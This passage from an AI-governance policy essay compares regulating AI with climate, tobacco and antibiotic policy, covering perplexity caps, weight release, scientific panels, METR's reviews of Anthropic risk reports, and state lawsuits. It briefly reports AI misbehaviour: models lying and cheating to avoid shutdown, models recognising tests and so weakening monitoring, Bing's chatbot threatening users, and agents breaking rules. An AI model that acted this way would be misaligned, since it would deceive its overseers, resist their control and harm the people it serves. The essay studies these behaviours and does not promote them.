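Tying the limit to monitoring, as Pachocki and his colleagues suggest, is more promising. Researchers can plant misbehaviour in a model and count how often the monitors catch it, which gives some evidence of whether people are still in control. That evidence would be weaker if models recognised the tests, but it is still more directly related to the danger than a perplexity score is.

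### What a cap on perplexity would miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected that companies under a cap would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning and could spend the time finding better ways to train models. Loss measures the model before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards its successes.

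Pretraining loss can miss large gains in capability. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A limit based on pretraining loss could therefore push developers toward training that they find harder to make safe.

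Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap, using 19 reasoning models with public weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points per year of release, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best public models overall. Advances other than lower perplexity therefore accounted for 52 per cent of the usual pace, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress less than that, because companies would move staff and computing power into whatever the cap allowed.

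*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) also reports a technical problem. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two published curves but not their heights. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could fairly easily build a shared test. They worry more about cheating. A model that gave zero probability to every token containing the letter Z would have infinite loss, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss subtler tricks.

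A cap could also cause a jump later. Companies would keep discovering better training methods that they weren't allowed to use. If the cap ended, or one company broke it, the unused methods would all be put to use at once. Something similar may already have happened on a small scale at OpenAI, if gw is right that it applied two years of research in a few months. While the cap was in place, thieves could also steal the methods and give them to a developer outside the agreement.

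Even so, Larsen and colleagues favour the cap, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. The extra time before the jump would still be useful, and regulators could loosen the cap in small steps instead of lifting it all at once. They would much prefer to combine the cap with limits on research into training methods. Those limits would reduce the stockpile but would be harder to inspect, since a new idea is easier to hide than a large training run.

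### Penalties that work without a known threshold

When scientists can't find the threshold, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives to cooperate. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, so joining was in a country's interest as long as others joined too. In the Magdeburg game, a student could gain at most €8 by buying fewer chips while everyone else bought all 20. A €9 fine for buying fewer than 20 would have removed that temptation without anyone needing to know where the threshold was.

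Shared technical standards can have the same effect. The oil tanker standards under MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, became more valuable to each country as others adopted them, because a tanker is worth more if it can enter every port.

For AI, the closest thing to a trade penalty is control over chips. A government could refuse advanced chips to any developer that didn't admit inspectors. This would work best on smaller countries and companies, which have no other supplier. It would work much less well between the United States and China, because each would have to punish the rival it is racing and could expect retaliation. Standards have a different weakness, which is that an unsafe model runs on the same computers as a safe one. Developers would therefore gain from following a standard only if customers, insurers or cloud companies refused to deal with those that didn't.

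### Steps that nobody can undo

Two dangers of equal size call for different treatment if only one of them can be reversed. Smokers can quit, and British doctors who quit early enough avoided most of the loss in life expectancy. Antibiotic resistance sometimes falls when doctors prescribe less. Finnish doctors cut their use of erythromycin and related drugs in the early 1990s, and within a few years the share of resistant bacteria in one common group of throat infections fell by about half. British doctors almost stopped prescribing sulphonamides over the same decade, but resistance to them in the gut bacterium *E. coli* did not decline. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that most people now alive will not see it return to its old level.

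Some AI releases are easy to reverse, and others are irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it the same day. If it publishes the weights, anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the company cannot recall those copies. The result is the same if the weights are stolen, even though the company never chose to release them.

An example shows how this can change the right decision. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, but has a 10 per cent chance of also doing harm worth 50 a year. The harm would become obvious after a year of use, but a year of testing before release would also reveal it.

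| Choice | Expected value over ten years |
|---|---|
| Release now and withdraw the model if it proves harmful | 86 |
| Test for a year, then release only if safe | 81 |
| Release now with no way to withdraw it | 50 |

Given the same risk, harm and benefits, a developer should release a model at once if it can withdraw it later, but wait if it can't, because a year's wait is then worth far more than the year of benefits lost. Testing may well miss the harm, which makes waiting less valuable. A trial period on the company's own computers is then better than either a long test or immediate publication.

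The calculation leaves out some benefits of publishing weights. Outsiders can study published models without asking permission, and Ivanov could measure the perplexity of 19 of them only because their developers had released them. An old public model also becomes less dangerous in some ways as defenders acquire better ones, so some of the harm may shrink even though the copies remain.

Rules are easier to write for the publication of weights than for the other thresholds, because a company knows when it is about to publish, while nobody knows at what perplexity a model becomes dangerous. Regulators could demand stronger evidence of safety before publication than before a release that the company can reverse. This approach is harder to apply to dependence on AI, where no single date marks the point of no return. A hospital can switch off a diagnostic system in a minute, but if it let its radiologists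 go five years earlier, it may have nobody left to read the scans.

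## Lessons that still hold, and what must change in them

Four lessons from climate change, tobacco and antibiotic resistance still apply to AI in a gradual takeoff. They are to measure early, to create an independent scientific body, to make companies disclose what they know while keeping them out of rule-making, and to act before proof is complete. Early measurement matters because, for example, a hospital that let its radiologists go can't tell how much skill it has lost unless somebody measured that skill while they still worked there. AI only partly meets the conditions for all four lessons, so each has to change.

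### Scientific panels on a shorter clock

The 1964 US report on smoking came from a committee of ten people who spent about fourteen months on a narrow question. Surgeon General Luther Terry had let the tobacco industry strike names off the list of candidates, which made it harder for the companies to call the committee biased afterwards. The IPCC covers a much larger subject and publishes a full assessment every five to seven years. Governments approve its summaries line by line, so they can't easily disown the findings.

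Both bodies relied on published research. This approach works when outsiders can publish most of what matters and the findings stay true until the report comes out. For the physical-science part of its latest full assessment, the IPCC considered only papers that journals had accepted by January 2021, and it released the final synthesis in March 2023. The climate barely changed in those 26 months, but at the faster of METR's rates, the length of task that the best AI models can manage would grow about seventyfold.

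Two international bodies now assess AI, and both work much faster than the IPCC. Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the International AI Safety Report. The researchers who write it have full discretion over its content, according to Bengio and colleagues, and take advice from people nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The first edition appeared in January 2025. Later that year, its leaders decided that one report a year wasn't enough, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They published a first update in October, a second, on safeguards, in November, and the next full report in February 2026.

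The United Nations General Assembly created its own panel in August 2025. Its members serve three-year terms from February 2026, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The preliminary report came ten months after the founding resolution, compared with 21 months for the IPCC's first report.

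| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Governments, through two UN agencies | Governments at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Who controls the text | Governments approve it | The expert writers | 40 members serving in a personal capacity |
| Timing | Every 5 to 7 years, with special reports | Yearly, with interim updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs |
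| Recommends particular policies | No | No | No |
| Right to examine unreleased models | Not relevant | None | None |

The last row matters more than the timing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) acknowledges that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Its charts show public models' scores up to spring 2026. By then, a company's staff may already have been using a much stronger model, which even a panel that published every week would miss.

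These panels are arguably premature. The IPCC could summarise climate science because climate scientists agreed on the basic physics and argued mostly about amounts. AI researchers disagree about whether the largest dangers exist. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs one of the AI bodies and co-chairs the other, regards AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called such claims "complete B.S." (Perlo 2025, *After Paris*). A panel may therefore agree only on platitudes, or may give one camp's opinion the authority of science. The UN panel cites models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down" as evidence of deception. Other researchers think the same behaviour could be habit or imitation, and governments that read only the panel's report might not realise this.

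But the IPCC also began before scientists had settled its main question. In its first report, in 1990, it expected that researchers would need another decade or more to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally. According to Perlo, strong agreement that people were causing the warming came in 2001, nine years after countries had signed the climate convention. So a panel can be useful before there is a consensus, provided it doesn't pretend to have one. Pitchforth and colleagues suggest that a similar body for antibiotic resistance could publish submissions that fail to win general agreement. An AI panel could go further and have the two camps state what evidence would change their minds, so that people designing tests would know what to look for.

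Political support for the UN's AI panel is weaker than it was for the IPCC. The United States helped to found the IPCC, but it and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the AI panel, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, by the panel's own figures, so it could give the panel the most useful access, but it is the country least inclined to do so.

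In a five-year takeoff, a yearly survey of the whole field would still be useful, mainly to the many governments with no experts of their own. For urgent questions, Terry's committee is a better model than the IPCC. Ten people with access to the leading companies' internal data could report within a few months on one question, such as whether AI systems now do most of those companies' research.

### Baselines, and tests that wear out

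Measuring a change requires knowing what came before it. Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in 1958, when few people were worried about it, and budget cuts interrupted the series for some weeks in 1964. Doll asked the British doctors in his study about smoking while they were still healthy. If he had waited until they fell ill, those who blamed tobacco might have overestimated how much they had smoked.

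Scientists studying the slow harms could sometimes recover a baseline that nobody had recorded. Bubbles in old ice contain air from before the Industrial Revolution. In 1983 Victoria Hughes and Naomi Datta tested gut bacteria that the bacteriologist E. G. D. Murray had collected between 1917 and 1954, and found hardly any resistance to antibiotics. They could do this because Murray had kept the bacteria, though he could not have planned their study.

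If companies keep the weights of old AI models, as Murray kept his bacteria, researchers can run a test written in 2028 on a model from 2024. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A rule requiring every frontier developer to do the same, including for unreleased models, would be cheap and would preserve evidence that nobody could recreate later.

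However, nobody can store the way people worked before AI. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many programmers didn't want to do some of their work without AI and kept those tasks out of the trial. The remaining tasks were no longer typical, which made it harder to measure what AI had changed.

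A poor baseline can also distort a rule. Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace of progress compares the current rate with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, as Cotra explains. Suppose progress is 1.5 times as fast as it used to be, but the company's records understate the old rate by a quarter. The calculation then gives 1.5/0.75 = 2, and the company appears to have crossed its threshold when it hasn't. If the records overstate the old rate, a real crossing can go unnoticed. Disagreements over the baseline are much harder to settle once the old rate is several years in the past.

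Keeling's instrument could have measured carbon dioxide for centuries, but AI tests stop being useful within a few years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened to MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. The best model scored 44 per cent when researchers published the exam in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86 per cent in 2023, and since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88 and 93. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much higher, and companies have stopped reporting their MMLU scores. Researchers wrote Humanity's Last Exam to be much harder, but the top score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

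When climate scientists replace a worn-out thermometer, they run the old and new ones side by side. AI researchers can do the same with tests. If two models get middling scores on both the old test and the new one, researchers can use those scores to relate the two scales and join the two series. The method fails when models improve so quickly that they all score near the top on the old test before any scores much above zero on the new one.

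METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but measuring it depends on finding people to do ever longer tasks. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing three people on each of thirty such tasks would cost about $720,000, which is a lot for a small non-profit but very little for a government. Time is a harder constraint than money. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, it will double before one person can finish a task of more than about 740 working hours. Beyond that length, the test falls further behind the models regardless of spending.

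The tests are already failing for automated AI research, the capability that matters most to the speed of a takeoff. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguish between strong models, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

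Records of what happens inside AI companies would stay useful for longer than exams for AI models. In 2025 METR urged the American government to measure how far leading developers had automated their own research. A regulator could ask for the share of experiments that AI agents design and run without a person, the hours between human checks, and the number of times agents break a rule. These figures are imperfect, since a share can't exceed 100 per cent and a company could lower it by having a person click "approve". But a share that starts at 10 per cent leaves room for years of measurement, and it tracks a change in how research is done rather than a test score. Companies should start recording these figures now, even if nobody yet knows what level would be dangerous, as Keeling did with carbon dioxide.

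### Article 5.3 and the industry that holds the evidence

Article 5.3 of the tobacco convention requires governments to protect their health policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under guidelines that member states adopted in 2008, officials should meet the companies only when regulation strictly requires it, make those meetings transparent, and refuse the industry's money, partnerships and help with drafting laws. They should also make the companies report what they produce, how they market it and whom they lobby.

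The justification for this came from the companies' own files. In 1994 Merrell Williams, a paralegal, leaked thousands of pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, and lawsuits later forced the industry to release millions more. A World Health Organization inquiry in 2000 used these papers to show that tobacco companies had secretly worked for years to undermine the organisation's campaign against smoking.

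Health ministries could shut the tobacco industry out because they didn't need it. Doll counted deaths without help from cigarette companies. The guidelines also assume an irreconcilable conflict of interest, since cigarettes kill people who use them as intended and it would be best for public health if nobody bought them.

AI doesn't meet the first condition. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025, and the companies being evaluated also design most of the methods for evaluating safety. AI partly meets the second condition. A developer gains from selling models that help people, and its staff would die in a catastrophe too. But it also gains from spending less on safety than the public would want and from persuading officials that its latest model is safe enough.

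Copying Article 5.3 literally would exclude some of the best outside evaluators. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic but used free tokens from the company. METR's home page also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have given it access and tokens. A health ministry would have to refuse the equivalent from a cigarette maker, but METR would have very little to evaluate if it did the same.

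### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports on the catastrophic risks of its models, and METR's reviews of them show how much outside review depends on access. In the first report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of its tests were exhausted. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and judged the report's evidence inadequate. METR agreed with the conclusion, but largely because of later evidence, including its own tests.

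The second report came out in August. When METR's staff reviewed its section on misaligned models, they saw only Anthropic's internal version. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part but made no redactions.

For the section on automated research, METR had much wider access, including a private version of the report. METR agreed that the July models had posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed on the speed-up. According to the public version, AI had sped up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as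 more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But 2 is also the figure in Anthropic's threshold for acceleration, so someone who read only the public version could have thought the company was comfortably below the threshold, when its own numbers put it just below. This can happen without anyone lying, because a company that writes its own risk report chooses the wording, and a favourable wording is often available. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting an outsider discover the gap, which no tobacco company did willingly.

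METR then couldn't show readers most of its best evidence. It could state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of which evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. According to Cotra, the missing material included METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause of the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, it included METR's analysis of what might slow progress down. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but said that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

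That defence is better than anything the cigarette makers had. Publishing their secrets would have helped smokers and hurt only the companies, whereas publishing a method that speeds up AI research could accelerate the whole race. For a similar reason, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* accepts that laboratories needn't share everything about their models. But Anthropic would want to hide the same details for purely commercial reasons, so outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction. Somebody other than the company should decide what to redact.

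### Evaluators with a desk in the building

For AI, officials should therefore follow the tobacco rule of keeping companies at a distance when writing regulations, but they should have very close access to those companies when collecting evidence. The draft SAFE AI Act would give them that access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies.

Nuclear regulation is a good precedent for placing evaluators in AI laboratories. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at reactors since the late 1970s. They walk around the plant every working day, and the regulator moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too loyal to the plant. An evaluator in an AI laboratory could see a model on the day employees start using it. METR's access, by comparison, depended on an invitation, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

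After the financial crisis, a review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned from David Beim found its supervisors too deferential to the banks they worked alongside. AI evaluators would face stronger temptations to defer, because AI companies can offer them much higher salaries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also notes that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology. Rotating evaluators and barring them from joining the company soon afterwards would help keep them independent, though both would make recruiting harder. Evaluators should also have their own computers and decide what the company may redact, subject to appeal to a judge who can see the secret material.

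Existing laws require much less than this. Since January 2026 California has required the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days, and send the state regular summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. The European Commission has wider powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But European legislators designed the AI Act mainly for models on the market, and lawyers dispute how far it covers models that are never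 released.

Whistleblowers can fill some of the gap, as Williams did for tobacco. California forbids companies to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger and makes large developers provide an anonymous channel for such reports. The strongest protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage those risks, so an engineer who notices something odd while training a model may fall outside it. The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but an employee has to know of a breach, and a dangerous internal project may not break any law. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* proposes that companies publish policies for their internal use of models, which would give employees a written standard to cite, and protect anyone who reports a violation.

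Mowshowitz supports another route, the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena needs no new law, but it would produce only one set of documents, some months after the events they describe. It may still be the best available tool in a two-year takeoff, because the evaluators in the draft Act wouldn't start work until 18 months after the Act passed. In a five-year takeoff, Congress could use a subpoena first and learn from it what the evaluators should look for.

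### Acting before proof, and the value of waiting

Under the 1992 climate convention, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures where damage might be serious or irreversible. Perlo recounts that when countries first met under the convention, in Berlin in 1995, the German environment minister, Angela Merkel, told them not to let disagreement make them "close their eyes". António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, gave similar advice about AI in July 2026: "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). This is good advice about starting work on rules, but it doesn't show when a government should delay a technology, and delay has its own drawbacks.

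Economists have a more exact version, usually called option value. Keeping a choice open is worth something if the alternative is irreversible and if better information is on its way. Suppose a government must decide whether to let companies hand their AI research over to AI systems, and that nobody could take the research back afterwards. The step is worth 100 if it is safe and costs 200 if it isn't, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it isn't. Going ahead now is worth

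0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40

Waiting a year uses up 15 of the benefit. If the step is dangerous, research during that year has a probability *q* of revealing it, and the government then refuses permission. Otherwise it goes ahead. Waiting is worth

0.8 × 85 − 0.2 × (1 − *q*) × 200 = 28 + 40*q*

| Chance that a year of research reveals the danger | Value of waiting | Value of going ahead now |
|---|---|---|
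| 0% | 28 | 40 |
| 30% | 40 | 40 |
| 60% | 52 | 40 |
| 100% | 68 | 40 |

Delay is worse than no delay if nobody learns anything from it. Waiting is worthwhile here only if the research has more than a 30 per cent chance of finding a danger if one exists. This assumes that the step cannot be undone. A reversible step, such as releasing a model that its developer can withdraw, would usually be worth taking at once.

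The same arithmetic shows when to stop waiting. If *q* is 60 per cent and the year passes without bad news, the chance that the step is dangerous falls from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent. A second year of equally good research would prevent an expected loss of about 11 but lose benefits worth about 14, so the government should go ahead. A regulator who is cautious in this way will eventually stop waiting, which answers the common complaint that cautious regulators always want another study.

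Two conditions are harder to meet for AI than for the climate. First, research during the delay has to be relevant to the step being delayed, and studying present models may reveal little about the next ones, especially if models can tell when they are being tested. Second, the delay has to prevent the harm. If there is an even chance that a rival will take the same step anyway and cause the same disaster, waiting prevents only half as much expected harm, so *q* has to exceed 60 per cent. A government that orders a pause should therefore fund the research that makes it worthwhile, and give its evaluators access to the models it is holding back from release or use.

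### Victims of delay, and rules that fix the wrong target

Caution can also cause deaths. Germany closed nuclear power stations early after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and burned more coal in their place. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the added air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Those deaths were much harder to notice than a reactor accident, because nobody could name the people who died.

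A broad delay to AI could harm people who already benefit from it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease and has saved thousands from going blind. A government that stopped all new uses of AI in medicine until somebody proved them safe would leave such people untreated. But the screening uses specialised software, which a limit on training the most powerful general models needn't affect. The potential harm to patients is therefore a strong objection to delaying AI as a whole, but a weaker one to delaying a particular irreversible step. It still applies to the narrower delay, because a more capable general model might find treatments that specialised software wouldn't.

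Early rules can also target the wrong thing. In 2009 the European Union required each member state to get 10 per cent of its transport energy from renewable sources by 2020, which in practice meant using a lot of biofuel. Researchers then found that biodiesel from palm oil could cause more emissions than ordinary diesel, because growers cleared forest to plant the palms. By the time the EU capped fuels made from food crops, in 2015, farmers and refiners had invested in them and fought the change. An early AI rule could create similar opposition to reform. If the law exempted models trained with less than a set amount of computation, companies would build businesses around the exemption and defend it after it had stopped making sense.

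The remedy that applies best to AI is to legislate powers and procedures early and let the regulator set and revise the numbers later. A statute can give the regulator access to internal models, the right to halt an irreversible step for a fixed period, and a duty to publish its reasons, without specifying which capability will turn out to be dangerous. Perlo similarly suggests that governments draft treaties before they need them.

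This approach gives officials a lot of discretion, and companies will lobby for every revision. An expiry date on each halt would limit the damage from a mistaken one, since the regulator would have to show what it had learned before imposing another. The access powers should not expire. If they lapsed during a takeoff, the regulator would lose access to the companies just when their models were changing fastest.

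## Lessons that mislead

The other five lessons suit AI less well: expose denial and sue, let disasters build support, agree a broad treaty and tighten it in rounds, price the harm, and limit use to preserve what is scarce. Each made sense for at least one of the slow harms and suits some part of AI, though usually a smaller part than its supporters think.

### An industry that announces the danger

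In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the new evidence on lung cancer. Weeks later they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put people's health above every other consideration. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that they already accepted the findings in private. When their files came out decades later, the lie turned the public against them and gave lawyers grounds to sue.

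Frontier developers have said publicly that their products might kill everyone, so a campaign to expose the industry's secret belief in the danger would mostly repeat what it has already said. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter about extinction in May 2023. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew the tobacco comparison himself in a CBS interview in November 2025, saying that AI companies that kept quiet could end up like the cigarette companies, which knew of dangers and didn't talk about them.

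Some people in the AI debate do argue much as the tobacco industry's defenders did. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) prints three unlabelled quotations and asks readers to guess their subjects. The first comes from a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, the second from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a Californian AI safety bill. All three are calls for better evidence before anyone acts, and they are hard to tell apart. Casper and colleagues also found that a prominent 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy didn't disclose industry ties held by five of its seventeen authors. A general note about unlisted affiliations was later added to the article.

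Asking for evidence of AI risk isn't the same as denying the risk, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks as one camp. Cigarette companies were dishonest because they asked for evidence they had already seen. Accusations of lying won't produce evidence that nobody has yet, though a rule requiring AI companies to disclose their test results might.

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes nearly the opposite accusation in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, a newsletter article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. He argues that cigarette companies asked for more research, while AI companies talk about extinction to distract politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and other existing harms. He points out that the warnings of 2023 came while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and that Elon Musk and other executives who called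 for a moratorium that March didn't observe it themselves. In September the President of the European Commission repeated the language of extinction and then praised the companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

Kayser-Bril has no document showing such a plan, and he says a secret agreement is less likely than executives noticing that the story worked. The plan would also be risky, because people who believe a product could end civilisation may well ask governments to stop it. He himself notes that the nuclear industry always played down its dangers. Researchers outside the companies had also been warning about superhuman AI for years before there was a European law to weaken. But he is right that a company's leaders can warn of a danger and still fight rules about it. OpenAI's president co-wrote the November proposal for limits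 on AI and also backed Leading the Future, the industry's campaign network. We can therefore learn more about the companies from what they lobby for than from whether they admit the risk.

### Research money and internal files

Tobacco companies also paid for science. By 1986 their research council was boasting of more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and lawyers usually chose the projects. They looked for other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) calls this "industrial distraction" and gives the example of tobacco-funded studies of asbestos. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so the research was important, but it still drew attention away from cigarettes.

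Abdalla and Abdalla looked for similar funding in the computer science departments of four leading universities. They could trace the funding of 33 professors who had published on the ethics of AI. Of these, 19 (58 per cent) had received money directly from a large technology company, and the figure rises to 32 when earlier jobs and student grants are included. All of the paper's reviewers at one conference gave it the lowest possible score, while two-thirds at another gave it the highest, according to The Register's *Big Tech bankrolling AI ethics research and events seems very familiar* (2021).

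At the four universities Abdalla and Abdalla studied, companies seem to have funded AI research in general rather than singling out ethicists. Of the 83 professors who worked on any kind of AI and had traceable funding, 48 had taken company money. That is 58 per cent, the same share as among the ethicists, which makes the ethicists' figure less damning. The money may still influence what professors choose to study, as Abdalla and Abdalla argue, but they say they can't show that any company intended this. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended only because lawsuits made the companies' files public.

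AI companies admit the general danger but say much less about particular models, so their internal files could still matter. The files could show whether managers knew that a model had failed a test before they released it, who objected, and whether a redaction was meant to protect the public or the share price. METR's review of Anthropic found a small example, a gap between the public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up research. Casper and colleagues describe a larger example, in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened its users in February 2023 and Microsoft patched it without ever publishing a report on what had gone wrong.

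A company can also be made to repeat its warnings in documents where omissions carry legal risk. After the September resignation that Hubinger was responding to, the investor Azeem Azhar said the extinction risk had "better appear" in Anthropic's share prospectus, SiliconANGLE reported. Shareholders can sue if a prospectus omits a serious risk, so a company has a stronger reason to be candid there than in an interview.

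### What the lawsuits of 2026 can reach

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and Idaho, sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving parents and the public by saying ChatGPT was safe when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

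Lawsuits work well for harms like these because the injured person can be identified, the conversation is on record, and only one company made the product. If OpenAI has to pay for such injuries, it will want to prevent those that cost less to prevent than to compensate. The states also have a recent success to follow. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Most of those states had sued in October 2023, so the settlement took nearly three years.

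AI products can change a lot in three years. Fortune notes that all the allegations against OpenAI may date from before August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that the new version may be no less dangerous. Either way, a judge could spend years on a model that nobody uses any more. A settlement can also bind later models if it specifies a result the company must achieve rather than a feature of the old product.

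For very large harms, suing works badly even if the courts are quick. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986: nobody can pay more than they own. If a disaster would cost *H* and the company is worth *W*, then a precaution that cuts the chance of disaster by Δ*p* is worth Δ*p* × *H* to the world, but at most

Δ*p* × *W*

to the company. Take a disaster costing $100 trillion, a company worth $1 trillion, and a precaution that lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. The precaution is worth $100 billion to everyone and $1 billion to the company, which will refuse to spend $5 billion on it. If the disaster kills everybody, the company's expected payment is zero, since nobody survives to sue or to collect.

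Besides injuries to users, Idaho's complaint lists "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the consequences of OpenAI's conduct. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, based partly on the company's admissions about the Hugging Face hack. A state can often sue over deceptive statements before anyone is hurt, so these claims have some chance. But OpenAI's candour makes a deception case harder, because a developer that has said publicly that its technology might kill everyone can argue that it deceived nobody about that risk. The complaints also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and other companies may conclude that it is safer not to make pledges.

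Lawmakers could extend liability further. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give a company like Hugging Face a clearer claim. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages when a small accident shows that a much larger one could have happened. The company would then pay for part of the possible disaster in advance, because courts might not be able to collect the money afterward. However, a jury would have to estimate the larger risk, and experts' estimates differ enormously.

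### Waiting for a disaster

In December 1952, coal smog killed at least 4,000 Londoners in a few days, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956. Coal smoke had been killing people in London for generations, but never so many at once with such an obvious cause. Supporters of AI regulation sometimes hope for a similar event that would frighten legislators but still be small enough to recover from.

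They may not get one in that range. Suppose the chance that an AI accident kills at least *x* people falls in proportion to *x*^(−α), a fat-tailed pattern in which a smaller α means more very large accidents. Let *s* be the smallest accident that would move a legislature and *c* the size of a catastrophe. The chance that the first accident to move the legislature is already a catastrophe is

(*s*/*c*)^α

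For a catastrophe of a million deaths, this gives:

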